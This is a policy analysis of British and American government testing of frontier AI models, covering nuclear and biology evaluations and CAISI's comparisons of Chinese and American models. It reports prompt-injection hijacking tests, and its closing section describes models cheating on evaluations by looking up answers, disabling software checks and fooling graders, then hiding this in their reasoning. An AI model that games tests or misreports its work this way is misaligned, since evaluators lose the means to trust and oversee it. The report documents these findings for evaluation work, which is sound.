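The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) assesses questions that testing a model cannot answer, such as who will use it against Britain and when. Its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* examined how attackers were already using AI and projected the threat to 2028. The centre's annual review for 2026 judged that AI was unlikely to change the basic goals of hostile actors but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency (NCSC, *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a probability of roughly 80 to 90 per cent.

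On 3 November 2026 the NCSC warned Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. It judged that China was likely the best equipped to carry out such operations, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). UK AISI had tested Kimi K3, one Chinese company's model, but that test could not show whether the Chinese state had something better, how skilled its hackers were or which targets they had studied.

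The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also knows the state of British defences. Its *Cyber chief* blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations with old weaknesses that AI could find and exploit. This makes the institute's results more worrying, because the lack of defenders on its ranges would matter less if many real organisations were also poorly defended.

Outsiders can rarely check intelligence judgements. The Mythos results include how many attempts the model had and how many succeeded, but readers of the warning about China have to trust the analysts, who can't reveal their sources.

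Investigations of real attacks also provide evidence. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He also said there was evidence that AI had helped the attackers who had just forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. The Prime Minister's Office was more cautious about that attack. The investigation was continuing, and the suspicion that AI was involved rested on the attack's speed and appearance. Counts of AI-assisted attacks depend on similar inferences, so part of the increase could reflect investigators looking harder for signs of AI.

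The institute now makes broad judgements about the future as well. Burnham based much of his warning on the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, written by the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. In December the institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Like an intelligence assessment, the letter gives a judgement and a level of confidence, but its subject is a technology rather than a foreign government.

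### A month without Anthropic's newest model

The weakness of the British arrangement became obvious in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without first giving it to UK AISI. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the institute had never before been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. This appeared at first to be the company's own decision. Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit the model.

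Two weeks later Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the president. An American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared their models with partners, and that it could ask "because they're American companies".

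This order is reasonably defensible, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software is dangerous to everyone who uses that software, and each additional tester is another place from which the model or its findings could leak. But British hospitals and power stations use much of the same software as American ones. The delay gave American officials a head start in fixing their systems and left the British waiting for information they also needed.

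Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, lobbied for a change of policy, and on 12 October the government announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from Politico's report to the restoration of access. The gap was longer for Anthropic's model, because the company had already left the institute out by 9 September. Narayan was "very confident" that testing would continue, but warned that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

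Britain avoids the American division by type of risk. The same institute can test one model for help with hacking, help with biological weapons and a tendency to act without permission, so Britain doesn't need a presidential memorandum to set which agency tests first. Britain hasn't combined testing with foreign intelligence, which remains with GCHQ. It also can't guarantee its supply of models, since the American government can interrupt that supply with a request to two companies.

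A civilian institute can also keep its results secret. UK AISI did not publish its biology results from the joint tests of late 2024, so outsiders cannot check them, just as they cannot check a classified American test. The institute decides how much to publish on each subject, and no law requires it to publish.

### What allies share

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, many of which Britain helped set up. The United States brought several of them together in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, the day US AISI also announced the TRAINS taskforce. The ten founding members of this international network were the European Union and nine countries, including Britain, the United States, France and Japan.

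The network has mainly shared methods. In their first joint exercise, its members tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on general knowledge, invented answers and the use of different languages. They needed neither a developer's permission nor a security clearance. They wanted to find out whether testers in different countries would get the same results from the same model, which they must do before relying on each other's work.

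Britain's most useful contribution is probably Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running evaluations. Several national institutes use it, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. Because they share the same software, one country's testers can rerun another's test and compare the scores directly. Inspect doesn't help them obtain a model that its developer has withheld.

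Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, can exchange far more sensitive material. Its public work on AI is mostly advice, such as the guidance on deploying AI systems securely that the NSA's AI Security Center and cyber agencies from all five countries published in April 2024. It is not public whether the NSA gives GCHQ its results from testing American models. If it does, British officials may have learned something about Mythos 5.1 during the September hold. But the institute could not have used secret American findings freely in its own reports, or checked them without access to the model.

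Earlier in 2026, before the hold, the American government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Bloomberg reporting that Stan cites. The two countries cooperated better on Chinese models. The British and American testers published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, weeks before the institute lost access to Mythos 5.1. Both governments want to know what Chinese models can do, and neither needs the other's permission to test them.

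Burnham has since offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and the institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. He wants an agreement in 2027, when Britain leads the G20, that would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want the institute to rely less on early access, by helping British testing companies to grow and by researching ways to verify developers' claims about their systems. These changes would make the institute useful to more countries and give it work to do during another hold. They would not replace pre-release testing, because a private testing company in London would still need access from the same American developers.

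## 2024 to 2026: what the Energy Department's laboratories can test

Civilian testers can check many dangerous abilities without knowing any secrets. They can see whether an attack works on a cyber range, and they can use harmless bacteria to test whether a model makes volunteers better at laboratory work. But nobody can safely try out a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon, so an expert has to judge whether it is right. In the United States, most people with that expertise work for NNSA and its three weapons laboratories.

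Suppose a model gives two different measurements for the same weapon part, and both look plausible to a physicist who has never seen classified designs. A weapons designer would know that one is useless and that the other could save a foreign programme years of work, but couldn't tell the developer which is which without revealing classified information. Even a list of test questions might show an outsider which steps are hardest.

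The laboratories are harder to replace than other testers. The Commerce centre could hire more hackers and biologists, but to take over testing AI models for nuclear risks it would also need weapons scientists with security clearances, classified buildings and computers, and access to restricted data. The laboratories already have all of these.

### The nuclear tests of Claude

NNSA began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024, six months before Biden gave it the task in NSM-25. Its staff first tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal information that could help someone develop a weapon. They then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, where experts can ask questions that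 they couldn't type into a public chatbot.

Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found. The main public product of the work is a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. NNSA and Anthropic started on it after about a year of red-teaming. NNSA listed signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list's secrecy level low enough for Anthropic's staff to see it, and they used the list to build the classifier.

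NNSA and Anthropic then had to test the classifier without NNSA sharing its secrets or Anthropic exposing its users' conversations. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 in all according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic made changes based on NNSA's comments, and the two repeated the process. This let NNSA point out mistakes without explaining the physics behind them.

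In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 per cent of the total, so about 73 per cent of the prompts were harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73). If the test used about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a hundred would have a good chance of flagging none of 80.

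That matters because harmful conversations are rare in real use. Suppose that 100 out of every 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects are harmful, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would catch about 95 harmful conversations and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so more than 90 per cent of its warnings would be wrong.

Anthropic did see false alarms when it tried the classifier on a share of real conversations. Events in the Middle East had led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately alarming, and someone working for a real weapons programme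 would presumably be more careful.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, with a background in nuclear safety, calls the promise that Claude won't help build a bomb "security theater". Khlaaf argues that a model can be no better than its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

This is a good reason not to treat the classifier as proof that a serious danger existed, but it is a weaker argument against the tests. A model that has seen no secrets might still combine published facts usefully or spot a mistake in a user's calculation, and only people who know the right answer can tell whether it has. Publishing NNSA's results would help settle the matter, but a weapons programme could also learn from them which questions a chatbot answers well.

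Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. Any company that does so will depend on the same small group of government experts to check its classifier.

### Biology at Los Alamos

The Bioscience Division at Los Alamos announced a study with OpenAI in July 2024. OpenAI said the laboratory's new AI Risks Technical Assessment Group would lead the work. Earlier experiments had given people written tasks and let them exchange only text with a model. The new study would put people at a laboratory bench with GPT-4o, which could also use images and speech. The researchers would measure how much the model increased the number of tasks people completed and their accuracy, using safe standard procedures in place of dangerous ones.

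The laboratory's announcement described tests with experts, but Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) reported that the first experiment would help people without skills in molecular biology. In the study that the laboratory described a year later, non-experts guided by AI learned to genetically engineer *E. coli* to produce insulin, which they then purified. Insulin is harmless in this setting, but a person making a dangerous organism or toxin would need some of the same skills.

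Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) reported that AI could improve novices' ability to carry out complex experiments, for good or malicious purposes. It didn't give the number of participants, their success rates or a comparison with people who had only the internet. Without these, readers can't tell whether the improvement was large enough to worry about, or how much of it came from the AI.

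Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a larger trial outside the government, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. Half of them could use only the internet, and the other half could also use models from mid-2025. The models gave no statistically significant advantage in completing the full set of core tasks needed to make a virus from scratch.

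The group with AI did better on 16 of 17 more detailed measures, so the trial doesn't show that the models were useless. Making a virus is much harder than getting bacteria to produce insulin. Both results could be right if AI helps novices more with single procedures than with a long project. Newer models may help more with both. A laboratory with Los Alamos's staff and buildings could repeat such a study regularly, but each round takes months, and developers now release new models faster than that.

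### Oak Ridge and the classified computers

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which is not a weapons laboratory, runs the Center for AI Security Research (CAISER). The center mainly studies how attackers could fool or corrupt AI systems that people rely on, such as tools that protect power grids. This is closer to the original work of the NSA's AI Security Center than to testing whether a chatbot can help a terrorist.

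CAISER staff use a tool called Lantern to evaluate such attacks and were preparing another, Photon, to examine large numbers of models, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*. Edmon Begoli, the centre's director, said that human analysts needed "months and months" for an assessment, while an agency might want to deploy a system within a month. The centre therefore runs tests on the laboratory's supercomputers. It also works with Homeland Security and two military research organisations to spread its methods. If these tools work as intended, they could also ease the shortage of time for pre-deployment testing.

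The Energy Department's supercomputers were the first to host frontier models in classified settings, Horizon notes. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer for national security research, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. Sandia is developing AI to detect threats and support decisions in nuclear command and control.

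The laboratories are using AI in these projects rather than testing it for dangerous abilities, but they could use the same computers for both. On a closed government machine, testers can question a model without the developer recording what they ask, whereas UK AISI has to rely on companies' promises for that privacy.

A model already in use at a laboratory may not be the right one to test, because the developer may have adapted it for government customers or may since have trained a more capable one. To test a model before its release, the laboratories would need developers to deliver each new version quickly.

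Congress has funded the partnerships, but mainly for science. The 2025 tax and spending law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, gave the department $150 million through 2026 for the laboratories to develop AI models with industry. The department's spending on testing commercial models for danger is not public.

### From a likely home to a minor role

In July 2025 the White House seemed ready to give the laboratories a larger role in testing. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, complained that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for safety evaluations. He wanted NIST to return to standards and measurement science, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*.

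Six days later, at an event recorded in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), Kratsios said that for chemical, biological and nuclear testing, the government needed the right experts at the Energy and Defense Departments and in the intelligence agencies. He said it could supply specialists from the national laboratories and "create the testing harnesses within places like DOE", meaning the software and procedures for running the tests at the Energy Department.

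He reasoned that an expert in biology has to question a model to find out whether it is dangerous in that field, and the laboratories already employ such experts. In his account, NIST would work out how to measure models reliably, and the laboratories would do much of the measuring. But he was speaking at a think tank, and his remark gave the department no new duty.

When Trump signed EO 14409 ten months later, the public debate was about hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), refers to "other agencies, as appropriate" rather than naming the Energy Department. The classified benchmark it established measures only cyber abilities, so a model could be unusually good at weapons physics without becoming a covered frontier model.

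Three days later Trump gave the department several tasks in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026):

| Task | Deadline | Energy Department's part |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for computing power, including high-security facilities and an AI test range | 3 September 2026 | Helps two White House officials who lead |
| Partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI, possibly including joint red-teaming | 3 October 2026 | Shares the task with the War Department, the NSA and the director of national intelligence |
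| Exchanges of data and AI models between agencies | 3 October 2026 | Shares the task with the same three |
| Strategy for managing the risks of AI in national security agencies | 3 October 2026 | Helps the same three, who lead |
| Standard methods for testing AI used in national security | 3 October 2026 | None |
| Using AI for national security through the Genesis Mission, the department's main programme of AI for science | None | Leads |

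The memorandum describes the test range, which sounds like the most relevant of these, only as a range for "national security use cases" and makes it depend on available funding. Officials might use it to find out whether an AI system for analysing satellite images works under attack, which is different from finding out what a stranger could do with a public chatbot. The red-teaming with companies could cover misuse, but its stated purpose is to help secure American AI technology, including against rivals who copy a model by training their own on its answers.

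When Trump replaced NSM-25, he also ended the department's assignment to test frontier models for nuclear risks. Nothing in the public text restored it, though a classified annex, due by 3 September, may have done so. The department keeps its existing legal powers, so its staff can still test models whose developers agree. But the testing has less protection than before if a secretary of energy or a budget official decides that it is not a priority.

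Horizon suggests that the laboratories could take over work if the Commerce centre's role in testing shrinks, and that their range of expertise would matter more if the government considered risks other than hacking. It notes that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects biology to have its own "Mythos moment" soon, though many people doubt this. If Ball is right, officials will want laboratory tests that take months to prepare, so it would be better to start preparing before the model arrives.

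### Security, and testing a supplier

Bringing AI companies into the laboratories could make both easier to spy on. The weapons laboratories keep their classified systems on networks with no outside connection, but much of the work with companies takes place on less protected systems. CSIS warns that a hacker looking for a company's AI secrets there might also find information related to nuclear weapons.

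If Chinese hackers broke into a laboratory to steal model weights, American officials could mistake the attack for reconnaissance against the nuclear arsenal and respond much more strongly than they would to theft. Fear of this response might deter some attackers, but others might target a company or university that shares data with the laboratories and protects it less well. CSIS therefore wants strict identity checks for a planned shared science cloud, and wants the most sensitive data to stay inside the laboratories.

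The department argues that it already controls access carefully. Jay Tilden testified to the House science committee that it vets all foreign nationals who want access, sometimes runs extra counterintelligence checks on those from sensitive countries, and can withdraw access if the risks change. Since 2018 it has also used a matrix to rank the risks of emerging technologies, including AI. These measures address the risks from visitors and staff better than the risk of a stolen password at a partner company.

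Testing probably adds less risk than joint research, because testers can bring a model into a closed facility and send out only a short report. Researchers who want to train a better model have to share large amounts of data. The model's weights are still valuable to a thief, so each laboratory that holds a copy needs to guard it.

The partnerships also create a possible conflict of interest, because a laboratory that relies on a company's model may be reluctant to report problems with it. Anthropic hopes to expand its work with the department under the Genesis Mission by giving scientists a version of Claude that can draw on fifty years of the department's research. It lists the nuclear classifier among its past projects with the department. Harriet Kung, as acting head of the department's Office of Science, said it was important to understand how private companies' models worked and to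 give the companies data for training new ones.

The department may be able to manage this conflict. NNSA has no power to approve or block a release, so a company gains less from a friendly tester there than it would from a friendly regulator. Los Alamos paid for its biology study from its own research budget, though it relied on OpenAI for the models and information about how they worked. Scientists who use a model every day may also notice abilities that a tester with two weeks of access would miss. Still, outsiders can't judge how independent the testers are when the department publishes so few results. Publishing the number of tests, the models and the methods would reveal much less than publishing the answers.

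The only public threat to the tests so far has come from a dispute between the government and Anthropic, one of its suppliers. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. In March 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. The department's statement did not mention the nuclear tests. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) found that federally funded laboratories were unsure whether they could keep using the model.

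Stopping the tests would not have reduced any nuclear risk from Claude, since the public would have kept using it. Trump partly dealt with this problem in NSPM-11. The White House told agencies to end contracts for national security systems with companies that repeatedly go against its policies, but allowed exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". Agency heads must report each exception to the White House in writing within 30 days. The energy secretary could use such an exception to keep testing a company's models after cancelling its other contracts, as long as the company was still willing to supply the models.

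## June 2025 to May 2026: the Commerce centre tests both American and Chinese models

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST and remained the industry's main contact in the government. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that a week earlier he had said people needed somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?", while promising not to regulate.

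### What the new name changed

FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the centre's main role as "more or less the same". CAISI would still write guidelines, sign voluntary agreements with developers, run evaluations and work with other agencies. Carvao (2025) saw a deeper shift in focus, from long-term risks and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition.

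Both had a point. Biden had told US AISI to test for the dangers of systems acting on their own and, where appropriate, to look at risks to civil rights. Lutnick's list included neither. He told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. CAISI could still test for loss of control under that wording, but such a risk is hard to demonstrate before it happens. NSM-25 was also still in force, so the centre formally kept its older tasks for another year.

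The larger change was the attention to foreign systems. Lutnick wanted CAISI to lead assessments of what American and adversary systems could do, how widely people were adopting foreign AI, and the state of international competition. It would look for foreign influence and for backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. It would also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

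The centre's current task list, published under its later name CAISSI, is almost identical to the June 2025 list. NIST has replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", and now refers to "NIST staff" instead of its Information Technology Laboratory. The phrase about leading "unclassified evaluations" was already in the June 2025 list, and Biden had given US AISI much the same role in 2024, so it is not evidence of a later demotion. The restriction to unclassified work applies only to tests for abilities that threaten national security, not to the tasks on adversary systems.

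### What the White House asked for in July 2025

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that CAISI lead the testing of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers and with help from agencies with relevant expertise. The plan's rationale was that America led in AI, so the risks in American models were probably a preview of what adversaries would soon have.

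There is a good argument for letting one body test both American and Chinese models. If an American model can suddenly write working attacks on web browsers, testers know to look for that ability in the next Chinese release. The argument is weaker for abilities that a foreign developer might reach first, or for behaviour that a foreign developer would train into a model but no American company would.

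The White House also wanted CAISI to:

- research Chinese frontier models and, as appropriate, publish evaluations of their censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points
- assess the security risks of using adversaries' AI in critical infrastructure and the wider economy
- help intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and White House offices to gather and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier projects
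- build and update national security tests with other agencies and research institutions

The third item gave a measurement office a part in intelligence work, at least on paper. The Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were to make a different comparison, of how far American and rival security services had adopted AI. The White House called these studies "net assessments", meaning comparisons of one's own capabilities with a rival's. CAISI's comparisons of American and Chinese models are similar, but they cover the products and not the institutions that use them.

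### Testing Chinese models

CAISI published its first large comparison on 30 September 2025. It tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the ability gaps were widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

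Later reports covered Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, in December 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July. For the last two, CAISI's staff used the settings that the developer recommended, and reproduced some of the developer's published results to check that they had set up the model correctly. These scores, in per cent, come from CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
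|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building browser exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Capture the flag (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Science olympiad problems (FrontierScience) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
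| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| School mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |

All of these models solve nearly every problem on the mathematics test, so it can no longer separate them. The gaps are much wider in hacking and on PortBench, which CAISI built and has not released. The capture-the-flag set is public and the gap is wide there too, so even if models saw public questions in training, that can't fully explain the difference.

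The private test matters most when a developer makes strong claims. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2 scored between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but on CAISI's private software test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI combines such results using item response theory, a method from school testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. Each model i gets an ability score θᵢ and each task j gets a difficulty score δⱼ. The model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)), which is 50% when the task's difficulty equals the model's ability. On the scale that CAISI used for DeepSeek V4, 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 should succeed about three times out of four on a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time.

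A single ability score doesn't show when a model is excellent at mathematics but mediocre at hacking. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, which is reasonable but not the only option. It also ran DeepSeek V4 on only some of the 285 capture-the-flag challenges and used the same statistical method to estimate its results on the rest, so the 32 per cent in the table is partly a prediction.

### Hijacking, safeguards and censorship

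CAISI also tests whether a model is safe for the person using it. If an assistant reads someone's email, an attacker can send a message containing hidden instructions to forward the user's passwords. The attacker has hijacked the model if it obeys. In the 2025 tests, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than the American frontier models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that agents based on DeepSeek V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48 per cent of hijacking attempts.

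CAISI's staff tested GLM-5.2 with 31 publicly known attacks, using four malicious goals and hiding the attacks in emails, calendar entries or documents. They picked the most effective attack for each combination of goal and hiding place on one set of examples, then measured it on another so that a lucky result would not inflate the score. None of these attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. The testers also used software that kept generating new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models they tested, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

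GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but none of ten tasks that involved building working browser exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, although the test measured how detailed its answers were and not whether they were correct. People who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals, so its capabilities matter more in the long run than what it refuses to do.

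CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation included a censorship test of 190 open questions on political subjects. CAISI checked the answers for Chinese Communist Party talking points and reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading talking points as the American models. The underlying rates were low. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, put DeepSeek's at 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

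Language made an even bigger difference with Kimi K2 Thinking. Using a larger set of questions, CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 contain no such test, although the White House had specifically asked for this kind of research.

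### Was the comparison fair?

Lutnick said the DeepSeek results showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The scores supported the first claim for the models tested, but the second is a policy judgement that no benchmark can settle. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, hoped the results would win bipartisan support for banning DeepSeek on government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

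Eric Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the evaluation a "political hit piece". Hartford makes open models with few built-in restrictions, so he has a stake in how governments treat them. One of his complaints was that CAISI had blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the weights on one's own computer, which sends nothing. That difference matters for privacy, but the hijacking results apply either way, because the tendency to obey hidden instructions is in the weights.

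Hartford also noted that CAISI had presented no evidence of backdoors. NIST listed none among the key findings, even though looking for them was one of CAISI's tasks. This offers only limited reassurance, since testers who don't know a backdoor's trigger can easily miss it, but the findings didn't support Lutnick's suggestion of sabotage.

Hartford also objected to the choice of comparisons, writing that CAISI had left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama. CAISI did include gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, but one model can't show how open models generally compare. Hartford asked, with more justification, why nobody had tested American models for American bias. A general study of political bias would have included that test, but the White House had asked only about Chinese bias.

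Outsiders can't reproduce CAISI's scores on private benchmarks, but publishing the questions would let developers train on them. In its report on DeepSeek V4, CAISI stated that it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and had not picked them for their results. This answers the charge of cherry-picking if readers trust CAISI, but they still can't check the scores themselves.

The best evidence of CAISI's good faith is that it published results that favoured a Chinese model, which an office that only wanted to discredit Chinese AI would have had little reason to do. In 2025 CAISI found that GPT-5-mini cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Seven months later it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher.

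In the safeguard tests that included GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the American models with their companies' outer filters on, as the public gets them, and the Chinese models without added filters, as someone running the weights would use them. The comparison helps a business choose between the two, but it can't show which company trained its model better. Small gaps in ability also mean little, because GLM-5.2 itself scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24 per cent in the later joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI.

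### Why a standards office assesses foreign AI

CAISI had become the American government's main public source on what Chinese models can do, an odd role for an office inside a domestic standards agency. The House Science Committee (2026) described CAISI in a January 2026 hearing document as testing "the most advanced American and foreign AI models".

Testing an open-weight model requires hardware and good benchmarks but no espionage. CAISI already had both, as well as access to American models for comparison. An intelligence agency could run the same tests, but it would probably keep the results secret, and businesses deciding whether to use DeepSeek need results they can read.

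CAISI based its GLM-5.2 assessment on its own tests and the developer's published results, neither of which covered unreleased models. The White House's plan for sharing intelligence on foreign projects might have provided information about such models, but CAISI's published evaluations do not indicate that its testers used such intelligence.

CAISI also has a conflict of interest that an intelligence agency would not have in the same form. The Commerce Department promotes American AI exports, and Lutnick told CAISI to help ensure American dominance of international standards. American companies gain when CAISI finds a Chinese model insecure. Publishing its methods is CAISI's best protection against suspicion of bias, so its private tests are more awkward for it than they would be for a university.

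### When models cheat

In late 2025 CAISI's staff found that some of the models they had tested, including American ones, had earned part of their scores by cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers implemented it. Models can cheat by finding the answer somewhere they shouldn't, or by satisfying the automatic grader without doing the task.

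The staff built an AI tool to search old test transcripts, and people then reviewed each successful case it found. In capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 looked up other people's solutions online. In another test, GPT-4o had to use a known software flaw to make a server hang, but it instead overwhelmed the server with an endless stream of random data, and the grader marked this as a success. When a check in a piece of software failed, o4-mini disabled the check.

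| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of transcripts with a successful cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (capture the flag) | Finding answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Looking up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Disabling checks to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | Crashing the server by other means | 4.8% |

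These are minimum figures, because the tool may have missed cases. Most are small, but 4.8 per cent is enough to change the result of a close comparison. In CAISI's December table, Opus 4 scored 66.7 per cent on CVE-Bench and GPT-5 scored 65.6. An error a quarter as large as the cheating rate could reverse their order.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked for this tried to guess the secret text in at least one capture-the-flag challenge, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none succeeded. A more capable model might do better, so a rising score could partly reflect better cheating.

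Crashing a server is a real attack, and a model's ability to find routes the testers didn't plan is worrying in itself. But a model that can only overwhelm a server is much less dangerous than one that can exploit the server's flaws to take control. If the grader counts both as successes, officials may prepare for the wrong threat.

Hamin and Edelman recommend reading transcripts, closing loopholes and telling models the rules clearly. They also want testers to agree on what each benchmark allows, such as internet access, because otherwise two institutions may publish different scores for the same model. Cutting off the internet would stop models from looking up answers but not from fooling a badly designed grader.

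The problem remained in July 2026. CyberScoop reported that every model UK AISI tested for cheating had attempted it, including GPT-5.6 and Mythos Preview. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often left no sign of it in their written reasoning. Testers therefore have to examine what a model did, which takes more work than reading its explanation or score.

### The agreements of May 2026

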